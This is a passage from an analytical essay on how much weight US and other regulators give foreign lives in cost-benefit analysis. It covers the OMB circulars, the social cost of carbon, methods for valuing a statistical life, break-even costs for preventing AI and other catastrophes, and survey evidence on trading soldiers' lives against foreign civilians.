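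The 2003 version lets an agency report foreign deaths, but only separately from the main total. It doesn't specify how much weight the separate figure should get, so an official could regulate more strictly because of it or ignore it.

President Biden's budget office replaced these instructions with OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023). In many circumstances the main analysis was still to focus on citizens and residents, and an agency could describe effects on foreigners abroad in a supplement. But OMB listed four contexts in which it might be particularly appropriate to move those effects into the main analysis:

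- They are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate.
- They are a useful proxy for national interests, such as security or diplomacy, that effects on particular Americans don't fully capture.
- Regulating on the basis of global effects could induce other countries to do the same.
- International or domestic law requires or supports a global calculation.

None of these reasons is a moral duty to foreigners as such. Even a radical realist could accept the reasons about proxies and cooperation, because they count foreign deaths only for their bearing on U.S. interests. The legal reason is different because a law may itself rest on a duty to foreigners, but the agency would still be acting on the law rather than on that duty. OMB offered these reasons as examples, so it did not rule out a moral reason, but it did not give one.

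OMB made an exception for visitors. If a new rule made foreign travellers pay for a medical exam or wait longer at the border, the regulating agency was to include those costs in its main analysis, since leaving out the people most directly affected would make the analysis uninformative. By that reasoning, a regulator in the running example should also include outsiders in the main analysis, because they make up 96% of the people who might die.

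Both versions count residents as well as citizens, so a foreign worker who lives beside an American chemical plant counts as much as a citizen next door. The 2023 version also expressly counted citizens living abroad. None of the four arguments for favouring compatriots would by itself cover all these people. Nationality and the assigned-protector model leave out most foreign workers, and coercion and reciprocity mostly leave out citizens who have moved abroad.

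In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and restore the old one. The order also limits regulation regardless of the value of *w*. An agency that issues a new rule must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and for the 2025 fiscal year the total added cost of new rules had to be well below zero. These limits concern what companies and people spend to comply, so a rule that saved a million lives would use up as much of the budget as an equally expensive rule that saved nobody. The order exempts rules on national security and foreign affairs, and OMB's director can waive it in emergencies.

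The administration went further for greenhouse gases. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, also told them not to put a monetary value on the effects of emissions, because he considered the uncertainties too great. An agency that follows this instruction leaves American as well as foreign deaths from climate change out of its monetary total.

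In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. Officials said this would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, points out that the figure includes none of the standards' benefits, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a modelling study published in August, put the cost to Americans at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. A government can therefore leave out so much that its own people appear to gain from a policy that makes them worse off, which is a different mistake from setting *w* at 0.

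The scope rule may well change again. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, expect that future versions will require separate national and global figures for climate rules and let officials decide how much weight to give each. They worked in the White House review office when it issued the 2003 version and acknowledge that this may bias them.

### A ton of carbon under three administrations

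The social cost of carbon is a dollar estimate of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Deaths are only part of that damage, which also includes lost crops, damaged property and higher energy bills. But agencies have used the estimate in many rules, and it shows how much counting damage abroad can matter. The figures here come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), and the global ones are for a ton emitted in 2030.

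| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Damage per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's working group, 2010 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 (2007 dollars) |
| EPA under Trump, 2019 | United States | 3% | $8 (2016 dollars) |
| EPA under Trump, 2019 | United States | 7% | $1 (2016 dollars) |
| Biden's working group, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 (2020 dollars) |
| EPA under Biden, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $140 (2020 dollars) |
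| EPA under Biden, 2023 | Worldwide | 1.5% | $380 (2020 dollars) |

The fall from $50 to $1 came from both excluding harm to foreigners and raising the discount rate. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% was enough to cut the domestic figure from $8 to $1, because most climate damage lies far in the future.

The effect of leaving out damage abroad is easier to see at a single discount rate. At 3%, the global figure from Biden's working group was $62, and excluding foreign damage reduced it to about a seventh, after adjusting for inflation. Trump's EPA used similar models, so the comparison is fair, though rough.

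A seventh is higher than Americans' share of the world's population, which is about 4%. In 2010 Obama's working group had put the American share of the damage at 7% to 23%. For the upper figure, the group assumed that climate change would cost every country the same fraction of its income, so America's share of the damage would equal its share of the world economy. Damage is measured in money, so a flooded house in Florida adds more to the total than a less valuable one in Bangladesh.

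Even when an agency counts foreign losses, they may not affect its decision. Graham and Noe report that Biden's EPA calculated global climate benefits for its 2024 vehicle standards but did not use them to decide how strict the standards should be, because it thought the estimates too uncertain.

American courts have not settled whether agencies must use a global or a domestic figure. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the Department of Energy to count global benefits in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal court in California faulted the Interior Department for relying on the domestic figure when it repealed limits on methane from oil and gas wells.

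The 2003 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraisal, told officials to quantify effects on non-residents separately where this was reasonable and might change the conclusion. It added that a proposal generally should not go ahead if it left Britain worse off, even if the world gained. But for carbon, British officials use a price based on the cost of meeting the country's emission targets, so the question of how much foreigners matter arises when Parliament and ministers set those targets. Germany's environment agency counts damage worldwide and gives extra weight to losses in poorer countries.

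### Four arguments for the global figure

In *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House review office, sets out four arguments for the global figure. He rejects two and thinks the other two are much stronger, though open to plausible objections.

Some argue that agencies should use the global estimate of harm from climate change because experts know too little to estimate the purely domestic harm. Sunstein replies that not knowing one quantity is a poor reason to substitute another that is certain to be larger, and that an agency could give a range. Graham and Noe add that since the global estimate is itself so uncertain, it is implausible that nobody could make a rough domestic one. The argument would not apply in the running example, because the state knows how many people live there.

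The interconnectedness argument for the global figure is that harm to foreigners also harms Americans. Some Americans live abroad, others own foreign businesses or buy foreign goods, and a collapsing government can endanger its neighbours and allies. Sunstein accepts that such harms exist but argues that they justify raising the domestic figure, not adopting the global one. If a drought ruins a Kenyan coffee grower, Americans may pay a few cents more for coffee, but that is a tiny part of what the grower has lost. The domestic figure would reach the global one only if Americans bore the whole of everyone else's losses.

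**Morality.** Under what Sunstein calls the moral cosmopolitan argument, the United States has a duty to take account of the harm it does to people elsewhere. The label is broader than necessary. Because the duty concerns harm the country does, a statist who recognises no duty to aid foreigners could accept it too.

The reciprocity argument for counting foreign losses is that every country would be worse off if each counted only its own. Suppose a ton of carbon does $10 of damage in each of ten similar countries. A country that counts only its own losses will spend up to $10 to avoid a ton that does $100 of damage in total. If all ten do this, each suffers from emissions that the other nine didn't think worth preventing. They would all be better off if they all used the $100 figure.

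Blomquist (2025), in *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of OMB's draft, accepts that Americans may be willing to pay something for a policy that makes international agreements more likely, but points out that the policy's value depends on uncertain negotiation and compliance. An agency that simply adopts the global figure assumes that other countries' response will be worth as much to Americans as all the foreign damage.

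Reciprocity also protects only those who have something to offer in return. The United States and China could each agree to count the other's people when they regulate frontier AI, and both would gain. A government that counted foreigners only for reciprocity would have little reason to count Kenyans, because Kenya has no comparable AI companies to restrain, and no reason to count the 50,000 islanders near the sea test.

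### The case for the domestic figure

The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi gave the best-known defence of domestic scope in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits* (2016). They argued that American regulators had traditionally measured benefits to Americans, and that a global perspective was a major departure. Applying it to all policies, not just climate, would in their view substantially change where the country spends its resources.

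A few thousand dollars spent on mosquito nets in Africa can save a life, while in the United States a safety rule that costs several million dollars per life saved is considered good value. An agency that valued everyone equally and could spend money anywhere would soon have little left for safety in the United States.

This is a serious objection to counting foreigners equally in everything a government does, but it has less force against counting the foreigners whom a country's own companies would kill. A government could consistently count harm that crosses its border, in every field from pesticides to power stations, and still leave out malaria because its companies don't cause it. Neither version of Circular A-4 makes this distinction, but cost-benefit analysis allows an agency to make it.

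The way agencies get their authority also supports Gayer and Viscusi's argument. Congress passes laws mainly for the benefit of Americans, and Americans pay most of the costs of American rules. Blomquist would limit the main analysis to benefits and costs that Americans experience within the country's borders. If an agency counted foreigners without saying so, voters might think a rule was good for them when it was good only for the world as a whole. Reporting domestic and global figures side by side would meet this concern while still counting foreigners.

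### What price for a foreign life

A regulator who decides to count foreign deaths still has to choose a price, and three methods are in use or under discussion.

The simplest approach is to use the domestic VSL for everyone, which sets *w* at 1. American agencies already treat rich and poor Americans this way. A factory worker in Mississippi would probably pay less than a banker in Connecticut for the same cut in risk, because the worker has less to spend, but an agency values both lives at the national average.

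The second method scales the VSL to foreign incomes. Economists usually write it as

*V*<sub>f</sub> = *V*<sub>d</sub> × (*Y*<sub>f</sub> / *Y*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>*e*</sup>,

where *V*<sub>f</sub> and *V*<sub>d</sub> are the foreign and domestic values, *Y*<sub>f</sub> and *Y*<sub>d</sub> are average incomes, and *e* measures how quickly spending on safety rises with income. If a country has a tenth of American income and *e* is 1, a life there is worth $1 million when an American life is worth $10 million. If *e* is 1.5, it is worth about $316,000.

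The EPA's 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon scaled the value of a life in proportion to income, which is equivalent to setting *e* to 1. The administration that chose the global figure therefore counted losses abroad, but gave a death in Kenya much less weight than a death in Ohio.

Scaling has a respectable justification when people pay for their own protection. If the Kenyan government required its citizens to buy safety at American prices, they would have less left for food, schools and medicines that might do them more good. But in the running example, the companies, their investors and their customers, most of whom live elsewhere, would pay for the strict rules. The Kenyan farmer would get the protection and keep her money, so this reason for a lower price does not apply.

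If the farmer has a right not to face a danger, what she would pay to avoid it is also the wrong measure. A mugger might get $20 by threatening a poor man and $20,000 by threatening a rich one, but that doesn't make it worse to shoot the rich man. A regulator should instead ask what the farmer would accept in return for bearing the risk. That amount could be much larger, because her income does not limit what she may demand. It would still tend to be less than an American would accept, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person.

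Standard analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gets it, as Cordes notes, which is not the same as counting people equally. Some economists would correct for this by giving more weight to money that goes to poor people. OMB's 2023 draft suggested a formula in which the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. If a regulator applied that formula to the country with a tenth of American income, each dollar of benefit there would count about 25 times. This apparently technical choice would raise the scaled value of $1 million to about $25 million, and *w* from 0.1 to 2.5. OMB did not propose valuing foreign lives this way, and both Cordes and Blomquist objected to including such weights in the main estimate even for Americans.

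The third method measures what Americans would pay to protect foreigners. The legal scholars Arden Rowell and Lesley Wexler explored it in *Valuing Foreign Lives* (2014), and David Dana's *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2010) made a related case for counting Americans' concern for people abroad. Cost-benefit analysis can already include what people would pay to save a whale they will never see, so it would be odd to leave out what they would pay to save a person. Because the method measures Americans' preferences, it is attractive to someone who thinks an agency should serve only those preferences.

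Cordes recommends something similar for environmental benefits. He reads the research as showing that Americans would pay something for benefits to foreigners, though perhaps less than a dollar per dollar of benefit. He would therefore report global benefits separately, treat the full amount as an upper bound, and discount it to reflect what Americans are willing to pay. He accepts a *w* below 1 as a fact about American preferences and does not argue that foreigners are owed less.

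Under this method, if each of 340 million Americans would pay one cent to prevent one foreign death, the total would be $3.4 million, which makes *w* 0.34. At three cents each, a foreign life would be worth slightly more than an American one. The comparison is uneven, because the usual VSL includes what people pay for their own safety but not what others would pay to keep them alive. The one-cent figure also doesn't scale to large numbers of deaths. For the 790,000 expected deaths abroad in the running example, each American would owe $7,900. A family of four would owe more than $30,000, which few would pay. So although each life is worth no less when more are at stake, the amount people would pay per life has to fall as the number of lives rises.

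| How the regulator prices a life abroad | Price | *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic VSL | $10 million | 1 |
| Scaled to a tenth of American income, *e* = 1 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Scaled to a tenth of American income, *e* = 1.5 | about $316,000 | about 0.03 |
| One cent from each American | $3.4 million | 0.34 |

The deeper problem with asking Americans what they would pay to protect foreigners is that foreign lives then count only as far as Americans care about them. If a war or an insult made Kenya unpopular, Kenyan lives would count for less, and companies would need less justification to endanger them. If a factory owner's family were willing to pay $50 to keep the fumes from killing a neighbour, nobody would think that amount settled how much the neighbour's life should count when the owner applied for a permit. Surveys and experiments can measure how generous citizens are towards foreigners,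 but not what citizens may permissibly do to them.

The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner objected more generally in *Climate Regulation and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011) that climate change involves moral and political disagreements that agencies' cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to resolve. The prices in the table support their argument. An economist can estimate *e*, or survey Americans about their willingness to pay, but data cannot show which method is right, and the choice changes *w* by a factor of more than 30.

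One response is to have elected officials, rather than analysts, decide how much weight to give foreign lives. That would make the decision more visible and more democratically legitimate at home. But the officials would still need a reason for the weight they chose, and the foreigners would still have no vote.

### Harm done and help withheld

All these methods count a death that a country's companies cause in the same way as a death that the country merely fails to prevent. For the duty not to kill, this matters more than which method a government uses.

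Suppose American regulators are considering two rules, each costing $600 million. One would make a chemical plant in Texas stop emissions that would otherwise kill 100 people in Mexico. The other would require American millers to add a vitamin to the flour they export, which would prevent 100 deaths in Mexico from a deficiency that no American caused. If the weight on foreign lives, *w*, is 1, each rule has benefits of $1 billion and passes. At 0.5, each has benefits of $500 million and fails, and at 0 neither has any benefits. A statist who accepts a duty not to harm foreigners but no duty to aid them would want to approve the plant rule and reject the flour rule, but no value of *w* produces that result.

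This happens because a regulator compares each rule with a baseline, which is a forecast of the world without the rule. The plant is already killing people in that forecast, so stopping it looks like a benefit to Mexicans, just like the vitamin. Someone who starts from the duty not to kill would use a baseline in which the plant kills nobody, and would ask its owners to justify the emissions.

An agency could deal with the two rules by using separate weights. If *F*<sub>h</sub> is the number of foreign deaths that domestic activity would cause and *F*<sub>a</sub> the number that the state could prevent but would not cause, the total becomes

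*H* + *w*<sub>h</sub>*F*<sub>h</sub> + *w*<sub>a</sub>*F*<sub>a</sub>.

If *w*<sub>h</sub> is 1 and *w*<sub>a</sub> is 0, the rule for the plant passes and the rule for the flour fails. These two weights come closer to what most statists believe than any single weight does.

Separate weights still wouldn't amount to a side constraint, because the plant, like the factory near the border, could go on killing people if its products saved enough Americans. Global accounting can make such trades easier. Under the 2023 version of Circular A-4, an agency that counted some effects on foreigners was generally supposed to count countervailing effects on foreigners too. That is a sensible safeguard against selective counting, but it means a medicine that saves 150 people in Kenya could offset fumes that kill 100 in Mexico, even though the people killed gain nothing from the lives saved in Kenya.

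A regulator who accepted the constraint would have to apply it before adding up costs and benefits. The 2003 version of the circular allows this by having agencies report foreign effects separately. An agency could list the deaths that a licensed activity might cause abroad, which would also help meet the international duty to assess such harm. Officials could demand an adequate justification for those deaths whatever the totals, though neither version of the circular requires them to.

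## When counting foreign lives changes the decision

The weight *w* that a regulator gives foreign lives can change the decision only when the measure's cost falls between two limits. Below the lower limit, the lives saved at home already justify the measure. Above the upper limit, it fails even if foreign lives count in full. A short calculation shows where the limits are.

### The break-even rule

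Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone. A measure that lowers its probability by *P* is worth its cost *C* if

*P* × *V* × (*N*<sub>h</sub> + *wN*<sub>f</sub>) > *C*,

where *V* is the value of a statistical life, *N*<sub>h</sub> the number of people at home and *N*<sub>f</sub> the number abroad. The left side is the most the measure can cost and still pass.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. In the running example, strict rules would remove a 1-in-10,000 risk to 340 million people at home and 7.86 billion abroad.

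| *w* | Expected deaths counted | Largest justified cost | Cost per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34,000 | $483 billion | $1,420 |
| 0.1 | about 113,000 | $1.6 trillion | $4,700 |
| 1 | about 820,000 | $11.6 trillion | $34,000 |

Giving foreign lives a weight of *w* multiplies the largest justified cost by 1 + *w*(*N*<sub>f</sub>/*N*<sub>h</sub>), compared with counting only domestic lives. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the US population at 342.6 million and the world's at 8.2 billion, so at full weight (*w* = 1) the factor is about 24 for the United States. It is nearly 120 for the UK, which has 69.6 million people according to the ONS's *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2026).

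The choice of *w* can matter much more than uncertainty about *V*. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the US health department's low and high values for a life as $6.6 million and $21.5 million. Using the high value instead of the low one roughly triples the justified cost. But if *V* is zero, *w* has no effect. Bryan Hubbell of Resources for the Future told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the EPA had begun setting *V* to zero when assessing the health benefits of cutting two air pollutants.

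The $11.6 trillion figure should not be read as a budget. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts American GDP at about $85,000 a head, so $11.6 trillion, or $34,000 per person, would be 40% of a year's output. People pay at that rate only for small cuts in risk, and would stop long before giving up 40% of their income.

When nobody knows *P*, a regulator can instead calculate how large a cut in risk would justify the cost. Counting only American lives, a $100 billion measure is justified if it lowers the probability by at least 1 in 48,000. If foreign lives count in full, a reduction of 1 in 1.2 million is enough.

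### The case from American lives alone

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only American lives. They wanted an argument that did not depend on the value of future generations, because they thought voters would refuse to make extreme sacrifices for people who may never exist.

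They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their estimates of the risk over the next hundred years come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. The combined risk is at least 17%, or about 1.85% a decade if it stays constant. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

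Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit:

1. At least five in every nine people would die in the catastrophe, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
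2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is comfortably more than the cost.

These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which puts the benefits at more than five times the cost. If the calculation also uses the official central value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

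They mention foreign lives as an additional reason to fund the programme but leave them out of the cost-benefit calculation. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million people worldwide, but the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if only the 181,500 Americans saved are counted. If the estimates are right, a radical realist and a strict cosmopolitan should both vote for it.

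A programme can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its items would fail alone. The wastewater network accounts for more than $120 billion of the cost, while AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. In 2023, OMB warned agencies against relying on benefit-cost ratios and told them to compare successively stricter options, which would mean judging the network separately.

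### Doubts about the probabilities

Ord's figures are one person's judgement about events that have never happened, and the cut of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement. To make the cut plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment explains what the cut means but gives little evidence that the programme would achieve it.

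On their most cautious figures, the programme must lower the risk by about 1 in 1,600 to break even when only American lives count. A sceptic who thought it would achieve only 1 in 10,000 would therefore reject it. If foreign lives count in full, the threshold falls to about 1 in 44,000, and the same sceptic should approve it. Giving a foreign life 0.2 times the weight of an American one would be enough to change the sceptic's decision. Counting foreigners makes the most difference for people who think the risk is small or hard to reduce.

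Some forecasters think the risk is small. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. These figures leave out disasters that kill billions of people but not everyone, so they are not directly comparable with Ord's. They also predate most of the recent progress in AI.

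AI safety research can still be worth funding if the low forecast is right. A 0.38% risk spread evenly over the century is about 1 in 2,000 per decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance would pay for itself by removing about 3% of that risk. But the superforecasters expected almost none of the danger before 2030, and a government that agreed with them would have had a weaker case for spending the money early.

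Shulman and Thornley can argue for pandemic measures without speculative forecasts. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

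### Doubts about pricing the death of everyone

Another objection is that, even if the probabilities are right, a price taken from car safety and dangerous jobs may not apply to extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that such calculations treat the loss of all human life as the sum of individual losses. Governments may not act as if they value it that way.

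Her evidence is American spending on detecting and deflecting asteroids. She estimates that this work halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would wipe out all or a substantial part of the United States. Spending a total of about $3 billion over ten years for that reduction implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per American life, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same period. Chevalier calls the calculation rough, and it depends heavily on how much the programme reduced the risk.

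The United States seems to spend less on asteroid defense than American lives alone would justify. This does not show that the lives are worth less. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, and that countries may leave the work to others because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Whatever the reason, persuading the United States to value foreign lives more would not help much if it does not yet spend what American lives alone would justify.

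Jones addresses a different problem, which is that money becomes more valuable to people as they give up more of it. His model assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Even so, if only people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%.

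In a third of those simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. It was also zero when Jones lowered the risk to 0.1% and kept his other assumptions. Under the approximation he uses for that case, a weight of about 0.1 on foreign lives would be enough to justify some spending.

The weight given to foreign lives matters less when the risk is much higher. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for a typical person would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. A country facing such a risk would have reason to spend nearly everything it could afford, even if it counted only its own people's lives.

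A strict cosmopolitan also has to worry that the same money could save more lives in poor countries. A commenter under the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* estimates that some charities save a life for about $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost up to $80,000 per life saved worldwide on their cautious figures, and $16,000 if it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. But this comparison is about how to spend a public budget, not about dangers that a country's own companies create.

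### Where the deaths would fall

When a danger threatens everyone, domestic lives alone can justify strong rules. In the running example, rules that cost $50 billion pass at every weight *w* on foreign lives. If the rules involve a long delay that costs $2 trillion, they fail at *w* = 0 and *w* = 0.1, and pass once *w* reaches about 0.14. Statists and cosmopolitans then disagree only about the long delay, and neither side has a reason to hold up the cheaper rules while they argue.

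Cooperation can partly substitute for giving foreign lives more weight. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. The United States could also justify paying the full cost if it gave foreign lives a weight of just over 0.02. Countries can share the cost without any concern for foreigners, but the United States would then depend on the others to pay. Chevalier warns that they may free-ride, or even take more risks while the United States holds its own companies back.

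The result is very different when the victims are mainly abroad. The test at sea near the 50,000 islanders would cause 500 expected deaths, all of them foreign. Preventing those deaths is worth $7.1 billion at full weight, $710 million at a weight of 0.1 and nothing at 0. If the company could move the test to empty water for $100 million, any weight above 0.014 would justify the move. A government that counts only domestic deaths would not ask the company to spend anything on it.

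Some dangers start in the first group and move towards the second. Chevalier notes that a government that invests in vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, whereas it cannot keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. Suppose the catastrophe in the running example were a pandemic, and the state had stockpiled enough vaccine to prevent 90% of the deaths at home. Domestic-only accounting would then justify spending $48 billion to prevent the outbreak, down from $483 billion. With foreigners at full weight, the figure would fall only from $11.6 trillion to $11.2 trillion. A country that protects itself well therefore has less self-interested reason to prevent the disaster, although almost as many people would die worldwide.

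### When the regulator governs a small state

If the same technology were developed in a smaller country, the danger to the world would be identical, but counting only domestic lives would justify much less spending to prevent it. All these figures use the American value of a life.

| State that regulates | Largest justified cost at *w* = 0 | At *w* = 0.1 | At *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $483 billion | $1.6 trillion | $11.6 trillion |
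| Britain | $99 billion | $1.25 trillion | $11.6 trillion |
| A state of 5 million people | $7.1 billion | $1.2 trillion | $11.6 trillion |

Chevalier reports that European estimates of the value of a life are about half the American ones, so using a local estimate would lower Britain's domestic figure even further.

A small state takes as much care of its people as a large one, since the domestic figure is $1,420 per person in every row. But the cost of making a technology safe depends on the industry, not on the population of the host country. If strict rules would cost a company and its investors $20 billion, and all of them live in the state of 5 million, its government would reject the rules on domestic grounds. The United States would approve the same rules at the same cost, so a company that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to move to the small state.

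Even a little concern for foreigners would change the small state's decision. A weight of about 0.001, at which a thousand foreign deaths count roughly as much as one at home, would require the government to impose the rules instead of letting the company go ahead. The government could therefore think that it owes its own people hundreds of times more than outsiders and still have to impose them.

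### When foreigners would lose from strict rules

So far, a higher weight on foreign lives has always favoured caution, because foreigners have appeared in the calculation only as possible victims. They may also benefit from the technology as customers, patients and workers. OMB's 2023 consistency rule would generally have required an agency to count these gains alongside the dangers. The rule no longer applies, but a regulator who counts only the foreign effects that favour one side will still get the wrong answer.

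Applied consistently, the test for strict rules becomes

(gains at home − losses at home) + *w* × (gains abroad − losses abroad) > 0.

A higher weight favours strict rules only if foreigners, taken together, gain more from them than they lose.

Suppose again that strict rules would halve the danger in the running example but delay the technology by a year. Part of the technology is a cheap system for diagnosing disease. It would prevent 600,000 deaths a year in countries with too few doctors, but hardly any at home, where patients can already see a doctor. The delay would also cost people at home $150 billion in income.

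| Effect of the strict rules | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented by halving the danger | 17,000 | 393,000 |
| Deaths because the diagnostic system comes a year late | about 0 | 600,000 |
| Lost income | $150 billion | none |
| Net value at $14.2 million a life | gain of $91 billion | loss of $2.9 trillion |

If the government counted only domestic lives, it would adopt the strict rules. If it counted foreign lives equally, it would reject them, because the delay would cause more foreign deaths than it prevented. The decision changes when a foreign life counts for about 0.03 of a domestic one. A cosmopolitan government that relied only on these totals would therefore let the companies go faster than a statist government would.

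The result depends on the assumption that the system would prevent 600,000 deaths a year. If it would prevent only 300,000, foreigners would gain from the strict rules, and giving their lives more weight would strengthen the case for those rules. In earlier work, Jones found that even fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI lowered mortality. Such totals do not settle whether the benefits justify a risk that people abroad never agreed to run.

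A regulator also needs to check whether the benefit and the danger come from the same product. If the companies could release the diagnostic system on time and hold back only the more dangerous models, the strict rules would no longer lead to 600,000 deaths. Counting foreign lives in full would then favour releasing the diagnostic system and delaying the more dangerous models.

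## How citizens weigh foreign lives in surveys and experiments

A regulator choosing *w* could start from what citizens choose when foreign lives compete with something else they value. Their choices imply weights from below 0.01 to about 0.6. Much of that range arises because people have to give up the lives of their own country's soldiers in some studies and only money in others.

When asked directly, 23% of American adults mostly or completely agreed that American lives are worth more than the lives of people in other countries (Heimlich 2007, *Say U.S. Lives Worth More Than Others’*). A far larger share favour Americans when they have to decide who dies.

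### Soldiers against foreign civilians

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine that Iran had started a war that had already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could invade Iran, which would probably kill another 20,000 troops, or bomb an Iranian city. According to Preble's summary in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017), more people preferred bombing to an invasion when it would kill 100,000 civilians, but more preferred the invasion when bombing would kill 2 million.

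Dividing the number of soldiers saved by the number of civilians killed gives the weight *w* implied by these answers. Someone who is indifferent between losing 20,000 soldiers and killing 100,000 Iranians gives each Iranian 0.2 times the weight of a soldier. If the number of Iranians killed is 2 million, the weight is 0.01, so the typical respondent's *w* lay between 0.01 and 0.2.

In a more famous result from the same survey, 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers, according to Sagan, quoted in Stanford News (2017). But some of those who approved of the president's decision would have chosen the invasion themselves, so their approval may reflect deference to a president in wartime as much as their view of Iranian lives.

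The same researchers ran an experiment in August 2014 that gives a narrower estimate. In the scenario, described in OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force*, American forces have found a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. Shelling it would kill 200 Afghan civilians and put no American at risk. A house-to-house assault would spare the civilians but kill between 5 and 50 American soldiers, depending on the version. At 5 soldiers, respondents split almost evenly, which puts the typical *w* at about 0.025, or forty Afghans to one soldier. At 50 soldiers, nearly three quarters preferred the shelling, so only about a quarter gave an Afghan a weight above 0.25.

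*Not Just a War Theory*, an academic article on the same moral principles, gives a more optimistic summary, that most Americans would risk soldiers' deaths to prevent a larger number of foreign civilian deaths. That is compatible with a very low *w*, because the civilian deaths could far outnumber the soldiers' deaths.

Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, objected that asking people to choose between soldiers and civilians reveals little about how they weigh several things at once. In August 2017 they showed 3,000 Americans pairs of strategies for a war against an invented country called Esor. The strategies varied at random in how many soldiers and civilians would die, how much the war would cost and how likely it was to succeed. People were about 20 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it meant three million civilian deaths rather than 3,000, and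 the effect was about the same for 20,000 American military deaths rather than 200. If people were counting deaths, this implies a *w* of about 1/150, or 0.007.

Respondents probably reacted to how many times larger a death toll was, though, rather than to how many deaths it added. A strategy lost about 20 points when American deaths rose from 200 to 20,000, but only about 12 more when they rose to 200,000, although the second step adds nine times as many deaths. A thousandfold rise lowered a strategy's score by 32 points for American deaths and about 20 for foreign civilian deaths. On this reading, a foreign civilian counts for about 0.6 of an American soldier when equal numbers are at stake. The same answers therefore support a weight of 0.007 if respondents were counting deaths, and one nearly a hundred times higher if they were reacting to proportional increases.

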